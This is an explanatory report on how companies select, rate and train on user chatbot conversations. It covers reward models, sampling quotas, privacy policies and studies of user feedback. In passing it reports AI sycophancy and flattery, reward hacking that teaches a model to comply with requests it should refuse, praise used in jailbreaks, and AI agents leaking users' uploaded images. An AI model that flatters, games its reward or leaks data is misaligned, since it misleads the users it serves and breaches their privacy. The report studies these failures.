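# How the selection and rewarding of user conversations shapes later AI models

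## How a conversation becomes training data and changes a model

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants record many of the conversations people have with them, and some of those records later become training material. What users ask, and how they react to the answers, can therefore change how the next model behaves. No company trains on everything. Someone decides which conversations to keep, which to sample and which user actions to read as approval, and many of these are decisions about a product, such as a default setting or the place of a button. They can matter a good deal. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a new training reward built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed. (Sycophancy means agreeing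 with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.)

A language model produces text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Its weights are billions of adjustable numbers that determine how likely each next token is, and training changes them. The training data discussed here comes from conversation logs, which are stored records of users' exchanges with a model, together with data such as the time, the product and the model version. A selection rule is any rule that determines which logged conversations a company stores, samples, labels or uses in training. A feedback signal is a user action that the company reads as a judgement of a response, whether explicit, like a thumbs-up, or implicit, like continuing the conversation.

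### From the chat window to the next release

The fullest public description of the whole cycle is probably Meta's. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, each drawing on conversations with earlier versions. Together with a few other accounts, it gives enough detail to follow a single imagined conversation through the cycle.

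Suppose a user describes her plan to open a bakery and asks a chatbot whether it is any good. The chatbot praises the plan but warns her about the rent.

A product influences what users write before anyone selects conversations for training. A service built around invented characters attracts role-play and small talk, while a coding assistant attracts half-written functions. The model's abilities also affect what users write. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that could follow instructions. People seldom typed instructions into the original GPT-3, which just continued whatever text it received, so OpenAI had contractors write the first batch. Later prompts came mostly from users of early InstructGPT versions, who presumably gave instructions because the model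 now followed them.

Next the company stores the log or deletes it. The product decision here is the default privacy setting, which determines whether conversations go into training unless the user objects or stay out unless she agrees. If the bakery owner has switched training off, her conversation is excluded at this step, along with those of everyone else who did the same. If these people differ from other users, excluding them causes selection bias, a systematic difference between the conversations used and all the conversations that took place. The choice of source can also cause selection bias. Ouyang and colleagues took prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a recurring notice told users that their data might be used for training. They left out customers who ran the models inside their own products, so people who were experimenting were overrepresented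 in the sample.

The user may then react to the response. In Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, leaving a heart requires pressing and holding on a message, then selecting the heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the model's messages receive one. A more prominent button would surely collect more clicks, quite possibly from different people. A missing heart is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues labelled a response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it had none, so a bakery owner who finds the advice useful and closes the app counts the same as one who finds it useless. Meta's character team also tried using whether the user writes again within ten minutes as an implicit signal.

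The company then draws a sample from what remains. Nie and colleagues filter the traffic for privacy and safety, remove prompts that nearly duplicate one another, and then apply quotas. At least 10% of the sample must be opening turns, because first impressions matter to the product, and no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations. Ouyang and colleagues capped each user at 200 prompts. Hearts were rare in Han and colleagues' traffic, so they raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% of a million training examples, about a hundred times the share in the traffic. Quotas like these help keep a few heavy users or famous characters from dominating the data, but they also make the training sample differ from real use by design.

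The judgement of a sampled conversation can come from the user's own reaction, or from paid annotators who compare alternative answers under written guidelines. Companies often combine several judgements and give each a reward weight, which sets how much it counts towards the total. Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and gave the predicted chance of a heart reaction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three otherwise identical training runs. OpenAI likewise says that the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape a model's behaviour.

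After the weights change, the company decides whether to release the new model. It usually runs an A/B test, in which users randomly receive one of two versions and the company compares their behaviour. Meta's character team typically gives each version 10% of traffic for a week and measures engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of the test's periods in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all, so a version that draws in many casual users can raise breadth and lower depth. The launch metric is also a selection rule, applied to whole models. If a company always released the version that people used most, user reactions would shape its models even if it never trained on conversations.

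The winning version goes out, the bakery owner comes back with a question about ovens, and her new conversation enters the log.

### How a selection turns into a change of weights

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model learns to imitate chosen example responses. For a prompt x and an example response y, training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

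where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. Each step makes the example's tokens a little more likely. Every token counts, whether or not it had anything to do with the reason for choosing the example. If the company kept the bakery answer because the user liked its tone, the model still learns to reproduce the rent estimate in it. A discarded conversation, for its part, teaches nothing; it is simply absent.

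Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, contrasts such token-by-token imitation with training that judges a response as a whole and can also show the model what to avoid. This second kind usually needs a reward model, a model trained to predict how people would judge a response, whose score then serves in training. The standard way to build one goes back to Bradley and Terry's work on paired comparisons in 1952. An annotator sees two answers, A and B, to the same prompt x and picks one. The reward model gives each a score r, and the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

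P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. This raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, most strongly where the reward model scored the rejected answer higher.

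This formula uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt would change nothing, so scores for different prompts can't be directly compared. This caused a problem for Nie and colleagues, who wanted to train on difficult prompts and at first looked for those whose answers had the lowest average score. Longer conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, so the sample ended up with about four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, which they had not intended. The researchers then switched to prompts whose answers varied widely in score.

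User reactions rarely come in pairs, because a user normally sees one answer and either clicks a reaction or doesn't. Han and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a single response receives a heart. However, the classifier can score well partly by recognising the kind of conversation, because it compares messages from different conversations and hearts are more common in some kinds (emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations, personal writing). Paired comparison avoids this problem, which Nie and colleagues found in their own models of user signals.

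Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from a reference model, in their case the fine-tuned model from which they started. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves general abilities, training maximises the average of

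r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the old one, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In the ideal solution, each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A one-point lead in reward therefore multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5. The penalty limits the effect of a bad reward but doesn't correct it. If the reward model overrates praise, the new model will praise more, by an amount that depends on β.

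Rejection sampling has a similar effect through imitation. The company generates several responses to a logged prompt, scores them and keeps only the best for training. Nie and colleagues also discard prompts whose best response scores below a threshold. This selection can strongly amplify a habit. Suppose 20% of a model's responses contain an emoji and the reward model always scores those responses higher. If the company generates four independent responses to each prompt, the probability that at least one contains an emoji is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so 59% of the kept responses have one. Fine-tuning on them moves the model's rate of emoji use from 20% towards 59%, even though no annotator asked for emojis.

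### Three routes into training, with different risks

"Training on user conversations" can mean different things. The bakery conversation might supply a prompt for the model to answer again, a response for it to imitate, or a label for a reward model, and it might well supply more than one of these.

When a conversation is used as a prompt, the company keeps the user's messages and the earlier turns but discards the logged answer. InstructGPT worked largely like this. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for another 33,000, while reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. One risk is poor coverage, since the model practices only on the situations in the sample. Another is that the model picks up an older model's habits, because the prompt in a long conversation includes the older model's replies and language models tend to continue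 in the style they find. Nie and colleagues tested this by removing all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that a model can inherit a habit from the conversation history and amplify it even with a neutral reward, which is a reason to clean prompts as well as rewards.

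Imitating logged responses carries the most direct risk, because the model learns the actual words, including errors and private details. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) studied memorisation at Google in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given its beginning, reproduced the rest almost exactly while a comparison model that had never seen the example did not. Most examples memorised during fine-tuning stayed memorised after the later reinforcement learning. Data used only to train the reward model was unlikely to resurface in the final model, which it reaches only through scores. Memorisation was more likely when they skipped the reward model and trained directly on preference pairs, as some popular methods do. They used small models (the main one has 1.8 billion weights) and partly synthetic Python code, so the ordering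 of the risks is probably a better guide to large chatbots than the exact rates. Rejection sampling falls between the prompt route and imitation, because the user's prompt comes from the log but the words the model imitates are newly generated.

Although labels leak the least text, their bias spreads the furthest, because a reward model trained on them scores every answer in the reinforcement learning that uses it. The habits of the few people who click can therefore affect the answers everyone gets. In Han and colleagues' data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users tended to leave hearts when a conversation ended pleasantly. Their reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since people seldom react positively to being refused. A language model trained on such scores may learn to say goodbye more often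 and to comply with requests it should refuse. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Checking the training data for sensitive content would not reveal it.

### Single pass, closed loop and memory

So far the bakery conversation has affected one update. If the company collects feedback once, trains once and stops, any bias in the selection enters training only once. Han and colleagues' experiment is close to this. They used one collection of hearts and compared the resulting models with a model trained without a heart reward.

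A feedback loop forms when the changed model talks to new users and the company selects training data from those conversations too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of how predictive systems alter what they predict, distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a model feedback loop, decisions based on the model's earlier output affect its later training data. In an outcome feedback loop, those decisions change the outcome itself, which then feeds back into training. A chatbot can have both. The company keeps the kinds of answers that its last reward model scored highly, and the bakery owner, having learned that the chatbot is encouraging, brings it more plans that need encouragement.

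InstructGPT already went through part of the cycle in which users' conversations with one model help train the next. Many of its prompts came from users of earlier versions, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that the later training steps could be repeated indefinitely. Meta's characters went through the cycle many times. Their training recipe starts from an existing model, Llama 3.1, so habits seem to have carried over from one version to the next mainly through the data.

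Companies have a commercial reason to train on conversations with their latest model. Conversations with the current model or a very recent version of it are called near-policy data, and they show the model in the situations it now creates. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint twice, once with prompts from conversations with the latest model and once with prompts from older versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Older preference judgements also become less useful. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred answer 61% of the time in that month's interactive chats, but only 50% to 51% of the time in the three later batches, which is about chance.

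That is distribution drift, a change over time in the mix of prompts, responses or ratings from which training data come. It doesn't prove that the model caused the change. Meta was adding features such as image generation in the same months, and its users may have changed for unrelated reasons. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes between drift with outside causes and drift that a system produces itself, using the example of a house-price model that learns from purchases made on its own recommendation. The two are hard to tell apart from sales records alone, and the same is true of chat logs.

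*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that, in dynamical systems theory, a system with feedback may behave better than the same system without it, so a closed loop is not bad by definition. A thermostat is a familiar example. Meta's team noticed that its characters' emoji use jumped around versions 11 and 12, and brought it back down in the next versions by changing the annotation guidelines and data. But that correction came from people watching a measurement separate from the reward, and a loop that measures only the reward has no comparable signal to guide corrections.

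Memory and personalisation don't change a model's weights, though to a user their effects can look the same as those of training. A chatbot with memory stores notes about a person and adds them to the text that the model reads at the start of later conversations. Other users are unaffected, and deleting the notes removes the effect. A bakery owner who finds her chatbot growing more flattering may therefore be seeing the effect of her own notes rather than of new training. OpenAI reported that memory had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Conversations shaped by memory are still logged, however, and if the company samples one for training, that user's notes can influence the weights that everyone shares.

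## What company policies reveal about which conversations are kept

A company can sample a conversation for training only if its own terms permit it. Whether the bakery owner's chat is eligible depends on which product she used, her account type, her settings, and sometimes her country or whether she clicked a thumbs-up. Companies publish these rules in privacy policies and help pages, so outsiders can check them more easily than any later step of the selection.

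Companies can usually train on conversations from personal accounts by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study led by Jennifer King of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, examined how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI collect data. After interviewing King, Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings* that all six could by default train on anything a user typed, including medical records, unless the user switched the setting off. King also criticised setting labels such as ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone". In her view, they appeal to users' public spirit and suggest that anyone who declines is making the product worse. If she is right, the wording itself leads more users to leave training switched on.

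She attributed the companies' interest to the value of fresh human text, because repeated training on machine-generated text harms a model. But half the messages in a chat log are machine-generated, so this reason fits the user's messages better than whole conversations.

Defaults have changed since King's study and now differ between products of the same company. The table gives the rules for personal accounts as of autumn 2026. Most come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), help pages from Microsoft, and Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). The defaults and opt-outs for xAI's chatbot Grok and for Meta AI in the United States are less reliable because they come from a press guide, Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*.

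| Product | Date of policy | Training default | What opting out covers | Chats outside training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Undated; live in November 2026 | On | New chats | Temporary chats; business, education, healthcare and API use by default | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Claude | Privacy policy of 8 July 2026 | User chooses at sign-up | Earlier and new chats, in future training | Incognito chats; business and API use by default | Training on: up to 5 years. Off: 30 days |
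| Gemini | 13 and 26 October 2026 | On | Future chats | Temporary chats; separate terms may cover work and school accounts | 18 months by default; 72 hours with activity off; human-reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| Copilot, updated app | App of 18 August 2026 | No training of foundation models | No opt-out needed | All prompts, responses and files | Not stated |
| Copilot, older app | Undated | On | Future chats | Work accounts, signed-out users, under-18s, six countries | 18 months by default |
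| Muse (Meta) | November 2026 | On | Earlier and new interactions | Interactions containing private messages | User can reset Muse to delete all data |
| Meta AI, US users | Engadget, September 2026 | On | No opt-out | Not stated | Voice transcripts on Quest headsets: up to 1 year |
| Grok | Engadget, September 2026 | On | Posts and chats, in future training | Not stated | Not stated |

(An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.)

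### Defaults and opt-outs

In August 2025, Anthropic changed its rule on which chats it could use for training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in online terms, describes a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic could previously train only on the chats of users who had switched training on, but after the change it could use those of anyone who had not switched it off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the same change as a choice. New users make it when they sign up, and existing users had until 8 October 2025, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. People probably notice a question that blocks their way more often than a switch in a settings menu, so Claude may lose more users from its training pool than ChatGPT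 does, but this is a guess without opt-out rates.

Companies also differ on whether opting out covers old conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out keeps new conversations out of training, so someone who opts out after two years apparently leaves two years of chats eligible. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training, although it can't remove them from finished models or from training runs already in progress. Scripps News quotes Meta as saying that a change to the setting for Muse, its new AI agent, applies to previous interactions too. Engadget's general statement that opting out never applies to old chats is therefore wrong for both Claude and Muse.

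Press guides seem to disagree about whether US users can opt out of AI training at Meta because they describe different products. Engadget reports that US users of Meta AI can't opt out at all, while Scripps News gives directions to a training switch in Muse, Meta's new AI agent. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* explains that Muse is separate from the existing Meta AI app, with its own website and apps, and that its settings include the switch. Meta confirms that the switch exists and is on by default. A US user can therefore keep her Muse conversations out of training but, if Engadget is right, can't do the same with Meta AI, the assistant whose heart reactions Han and colleagues used. The evidence that Meta AI lacks this control is Engadget's report rather than a Meta document, though Meta's *Turn off or retake setup photos for AI images of you* states without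 qualification that the company uses interactions with its AIs to improve AI at Meta.

There is similar confusion about Copilot. Engadget and Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* both say that it trains on conversations unless the user opts out, which fits the older Copilot app. For the version available since 18 August 2026, Microsoft says that it does not use prompts, responses or file contents to train foundation models, the large general models on which it builds its products. Microsoft may still use optional feedback to improve Copilot, but not to train those models. If people move to the new app, a large source of consumer conversations will mostly stop being available for training foundation models.

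Engadget reports that the social network X enrols every account in Grok's training by default, and that the setting covers public posts as well as chats. A model trained on both would learn from people addressing an audience as well as people asking a machine for help.

### What retention periods do and don't tell

A company can't train on a conversation it has deleted, but it may keep conversations for other reasons, so not every stored conversation is eligible for training. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required business customers who previously had no data retention to accept 30 days of it to use its most capable models. *Anthropic's Data retention practices for Covered Models (2026)* gives the purpose as detecting misuse that only becomes visible across many requests, such as an attacker trying hundreds of variations of one prompt.

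When a user turns training on, Anthropic may keep chats they start or resume after that in its training pipelines, in de-identified form, for up to five years. For users with training off, Anthropic refers to its "existing 30-day data retention period". Its retention page describes this more narrowly, saying that chats are removed from back-end storage within 30 days after the user deletes them. The figure is therefore best read as a limit on how long deleted chats remain, and a user with training off who never deletes chats may still have old ones in their history.

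How long Google keeps chats depends on a setting called Keep Activity. When it is on, Google saves chats, may train on them, and deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. When it is off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours to run the service and protect users. When human reviewers have read a chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history. Under the default settings, then, only reviewed chats are kept past 18 months, and any training set that reaches back two years would over-represent them.

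Long retention also lets a company train on conversations with models it replaced long ago. Five years of Claude chats would span many model versions. Nie and colleagues found at Meta that prompts from the latest model worked better than older ones. This suggests that a company would often prefer recent conversations, but a retention limit doesn't show which ones it uses.

### Ways back into training after an opt-out

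Users who have turned training off can still make a conversation available for training by giving feedback on it. At OpenAI, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does this for the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude, under which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The rule also applies to Anthropic's business customers, whose chats the company otherwise excludes from training by default.

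Google's rule is the broadest. When a user with Keep Activity off submits feedback, Google collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. It may use all of this to develop its machine-learning technologies. A complaint about a wrong oven temperature could therefore make a whole day's conversations eligible for that use, including unrelated ones.

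A hypothetical example shows the effect of the simpler rule, under which rating a conversation lets the company train on it even if the user has opted out. Suppose users hold a million conversations, 30% of them by people who have opted out, and each group rates 1% of its conversations. The company may train on 700,000 conversations from users who have not opted out and 3,000 from those who have. Those who opted out supply 0.4% of the eligible conversations but 30% of the rated ones. A reward model trained on the ratings would therefore reflect their tastes in proportion to their share of all conversations. A random sample of prompts from the eligible conversations would include very few of theirs, and those few would all come from conversations they had rated.

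Anthropic and OpenAI may both use some conversations for safety purposes even when the user has opted out of training. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation for review, the company may use it to improve its enforcement, which includes training models for its Safeguards team. It keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. OpenAI makes an exception for its Trusted Access programs, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity. During sessions of one of these programs, Daybreak, it may use content to improve its models even if the training setting is off, and it says this is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

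The flagging rule can create a small feedback loop. A safety classifier flags suspicious chats, and those chats help train the next classifier. Harmful conversations that the first classifier missed don't enter the training data this way, so the next one may miss similar conversations unless the company also labels a random sample. This is an inference from the rule, and Anthropic may well use other data that correct for the problem.

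Human reviewers can change what a model learns from a conversation as well as choose which conversations it learns from. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. The models then learn from a user's logged question paired with a reviewer's answer. Turning off Keep Activity stops human review for product improvement but not for safety. Microsoft offers no opt-out from human review in the older Copilot app, saying that investigators need to review conversations when they suspect a violation.

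### Whose conversations the rules favour

The policies don't give the make-up of the eligible pool, so everything under this heading is inference from the rules. How far an exclusion distorts the pool depends on how many conversations it removes and how unusual they are. For any topic,

share in eligible chats − share in all chats = q × (share in eligible chats − share in excluded chats),

where q is the excluded fraction of all conversations. Suppose a rule removes 10% of chats, and that health questions make up 20% of the removed chats but 5% of the rest. Health's true share is 6.5%, yet the training pool shows 5%, and about 31% of all the health questions have gone missing. Had the removed chats resembled the others, the pool would merely be smaller.

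Excluding business and API conversations probably removes the most distinctive material. It takes out work inside large organisations and nearly everything people do through other companies' products. Conversations from freelancers and hobbyists on personal plans remain, including their sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A company that trained only on these would have plenty of homework, travel plans and side projects, but little of the contract review or customer service that its business customers pay for.

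Individual opt-outs presumably remove people who worry about privacy, have a professional duty to keep secrets, or know where the settings are. Kantrowitz calls the settings somewhat hard to find, which would tilt the remaining pool towards less technical users. But OpenAI has a separate control for the fuller context around tasks in Codex, its coding agent, and changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it, so even a careful user can miss one of the two.

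Temporary and incognito chats exclude individual conversations from training rather than whole users. A bakery owner may leave training on when she works on her business plan, then open a temporary chat to ask about a lump in her breast or her failing marriage. The company's training data would then include her business plan but not the conversations in which a badly judged answer could hurt her most. Deletion has a similar effect. Anthropic won't use deleted chats for future training, so the data loses conversations that people regret but keeps ones they forget about.

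Some of Google's features, however, give users a reason to allow training. Gemini can connect to Google Workspace, or carry out tasks through a remote browser, only when Keep Activity is on. People who want Gemini to act on their behalf must therefore accept training, so these longer, multi-step conversations should be well represented among the eligible ones. Users who give up these features for privacy will contribute no such conversations.

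Microsoft also excludes conversations by location. *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) excluded the European Economic Area from training until further notice. The later policy for the older Copilot app instead excludes Brazil, China (but not Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. Microsoft argues that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. If so, the exclusions would disadvantage speakers of Korean, Hebrew and Vietnamese more than speakers of English, whose conversations arrive from many other countries. The Copilot policy also excludes signed-out users and under-18s. OpenAI includes signed-out users by default and saves their choice in the browser, so someone who opts out on a laptop would have to opt out again when using a phone without signing in.

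These biases can all arise without a feedback loop, but they affect the loop by determining whose reactions can influence the next model. If that model serves the eligible users a little better, they may use it more and supply an even larger share of later conversations.

### From permission to actual use

Most of the policies use the word "may", but OpenAI's help page states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. More specific evidence came from an incident in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had leaked 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users, posting them to image-hosting sites as unlisted links. Scripps News reported that the images came from OpenAI's training data, and that the agents could access them because the company trains partly on anonymised user data. OpenAI said that it removes names, contact details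 and metadata before training, but declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated.

The disclosure shows that user uploads had passed from the product into OpenAI's training data, which a policy alone can't show. It reveals little about selection, because the 53 images are only the ones that agents happened to post. They don't show how many user images the data contain or why OpenAI had chosen these. The disclosure also doesn't show which stage of training used the images or whether they changed any model's behaviour.

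That gap remains for every product in the table. A user who has left training on knows that her chat is eligible, but she can't tell from the policy whether the company sampled it, discarded it as a near-duplicate, or used it as a prompt, an example or a label. Under the same terms, the chance of selection could be one in ten or one in a million. Companies seldom publish details such as the quotas of Meta's character team unless researchers write a paper or a law requires disclosure. Google discloses at least one selection step in its notice, which says that reviewers read "a subset of chats", but it doesn't give the size of that subset or the rule for choosing it.

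## What studies of chat logs and ratings show about user feedback

Most of the conversations a company may train on have no rating. A company that learns from user reactions learns from the people who choose to react and the conversations that prompt them to. This self-selection can heavily bias the data.

Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations in a day. One in ten is emotional, about a breakup perhaps, or a lonely evening, and 0.5% of these draw a positive reaction. Only 0.05% of the other 900,000 do. The emotional conversations then supply 500 positive labels and all the rest supply 450, so a tenth of the traffic accounts for about 53% of the labels. In general,

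share of labels = pk / (pk + 1 − p),

where p is the share of traffic and k is how many times more often that kind of conversation draws a reaction (here 0.1 and 10). If the next model is warmer and emotional conversations grow to 15% of traffic, they will supply 64% of the labels, although nobody has changed their clicking habits. Every click may be sincere. But a reward model trained on these clicks learns more about comforting people than about everything else the chatbot does.

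### Feedback in the user's next message

Users also give feedback in their messages. If the chatbot omits the bakery's rent, the bakery's owner may write "you left out the rent", which is both a criticism of the response and a hint about how to fix it. Researchers have looked for such messages in two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, from a website that people visit largely to compare models. WildChat contains conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their logs.

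Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. After excluding those that were offensive or not in English, they found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations. Users repeated or rephrased the request in 37 instances, told the model it was wrong in 31, asked for something missing in 24, and expressed approval in only nine. The researchers suggest that approval is rare because users may get a better answer by correcting the model but gain nothing by thanking it. Even if their users are equally satisfied, a company that collects follow-up messages will therefore see mostly complaints, while one that collects heart reactions will see only approval.

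The researchers then used Mixtral, an open language model, to search for feedback automatically. In a check against their own reading, 58 of the 134 instances it flagged were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real ones. They ran it on 334,319 conversations and got 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for each positive. A careful reader would probably reject many of these, although the researchers found a good number of the errors in the check debatable, and none of them involved labeling a complaint as praise.

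Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from the two collections. Feedback made up more than half of the messages in later turns, again with little praise. They then used an automatic classifier to sample 1,000 prompts whose answers users had praised and 1,000 whose answers users had complained about, and compared both samples with 1,000 random prompts. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than those in the other two samples. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users praised the model to encourage it to do more as part of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules.

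In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, meaning they were specific and demanding, while in LMSYS-Chat-1M they had the lowest. A company that trained on praised answers would get good examples from WildChat and a fair number of successful jailbreaks from LMSYS-Chat-1M. However, the classifier found only 36% of the feedback in a test on the hand-labelled conversations, so the small differences in toxicity and quality are uncertain.

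Even a clear complaint may be poor training data for a model that serves everyone, because it may reflect only one user's preference. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, which other people who ask for pasta may not want. When the researchers used a language model to classify real complaints, it classified only 48% as applicable to all future users with the same question. A human checker agreed with 86% of the classifications in a sample.

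### Whether complaints make better models

The 2024 and 2025 studies both also trained models, with different results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 8,448 responses that users had praised. A human annotator preferred the tuned models to the originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the originals had never been trained to hold a conversation, so much of the gain may have come simply from training on conversations. Selecting praised responses seems to have added little. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the largest model beat its original 78% of the time after training on praised responses and 75% of the time after training on the same number of randomly chosen chats.

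Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints helps in training a model. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite responses that had drawn complaints, either from the original request alone or with the complaint included. Then they fine-tuned two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. With WildChat data, including the complaints raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow explicit instructions less closely. They call user feedback a noisy learning signal, though a useful source of information about users.

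In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that user feedback does improve answers, but automatic judges don't detect the improvement. They took 500 hard prompts with good answers and planted errors in the answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without a simulated user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two models they tested, fixed 86% of the errors without a complaint and 96% when the complaint explained the fix. In a smaller test, a complaint that only said the answer was wrong raised the rate to 90%. A stronger Gemini model then compared the two revisions. In cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the error, it preferred that revision just 55% of the time, and 34% when the complaints came from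 real chat logs.

The experiment with planted errors is fairly convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The experiment with real complaints is weaker. It counted a revision as successful if it addressed the complaint, which favours revisions by a writer who had seen the complaint, and the automatic verdicts agreed with a human's only slightly better than chance. The researchers also revised single answers and trained no model. They expect the result to carry over to training, but the losses Liu and colleagues found on WildBench are more direct evidence about training, although an automatic judge produced those scores too.

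If language models are unreliable judges of users' corrections, a company's automatic filter that keeps a correction only when a model prefers the corrected answer would often discard the most useful corrections, those of errors the model can't detect itself.

### Immediate approval and later benefit

The bakery owner can tell at once whether a reply is friendly, and within a minute whether a recipe conversion is correct. It may take her a year to learn whether the chatbot was right about her business plan. She rates that advice long before then, so a thumbs-up measures how it felt when she read it.

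The largest study of such ratings comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment potential and distinguish three forms:

- The model may distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming that her family is spying on her.
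- The user may hand over a moral judgement, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- The user may hand over a personal decision or action, such as the exact wording of a breakup message.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations, and on a test set over 95% of its grades were within one severity level of a human's. Severe distortion of reality was the most common severe form, appearing in 0.076% of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe cases of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

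The researchers also analyzed more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up to a higher share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than of rated conversations overall. This was true of all three forms and within individual subject areas.

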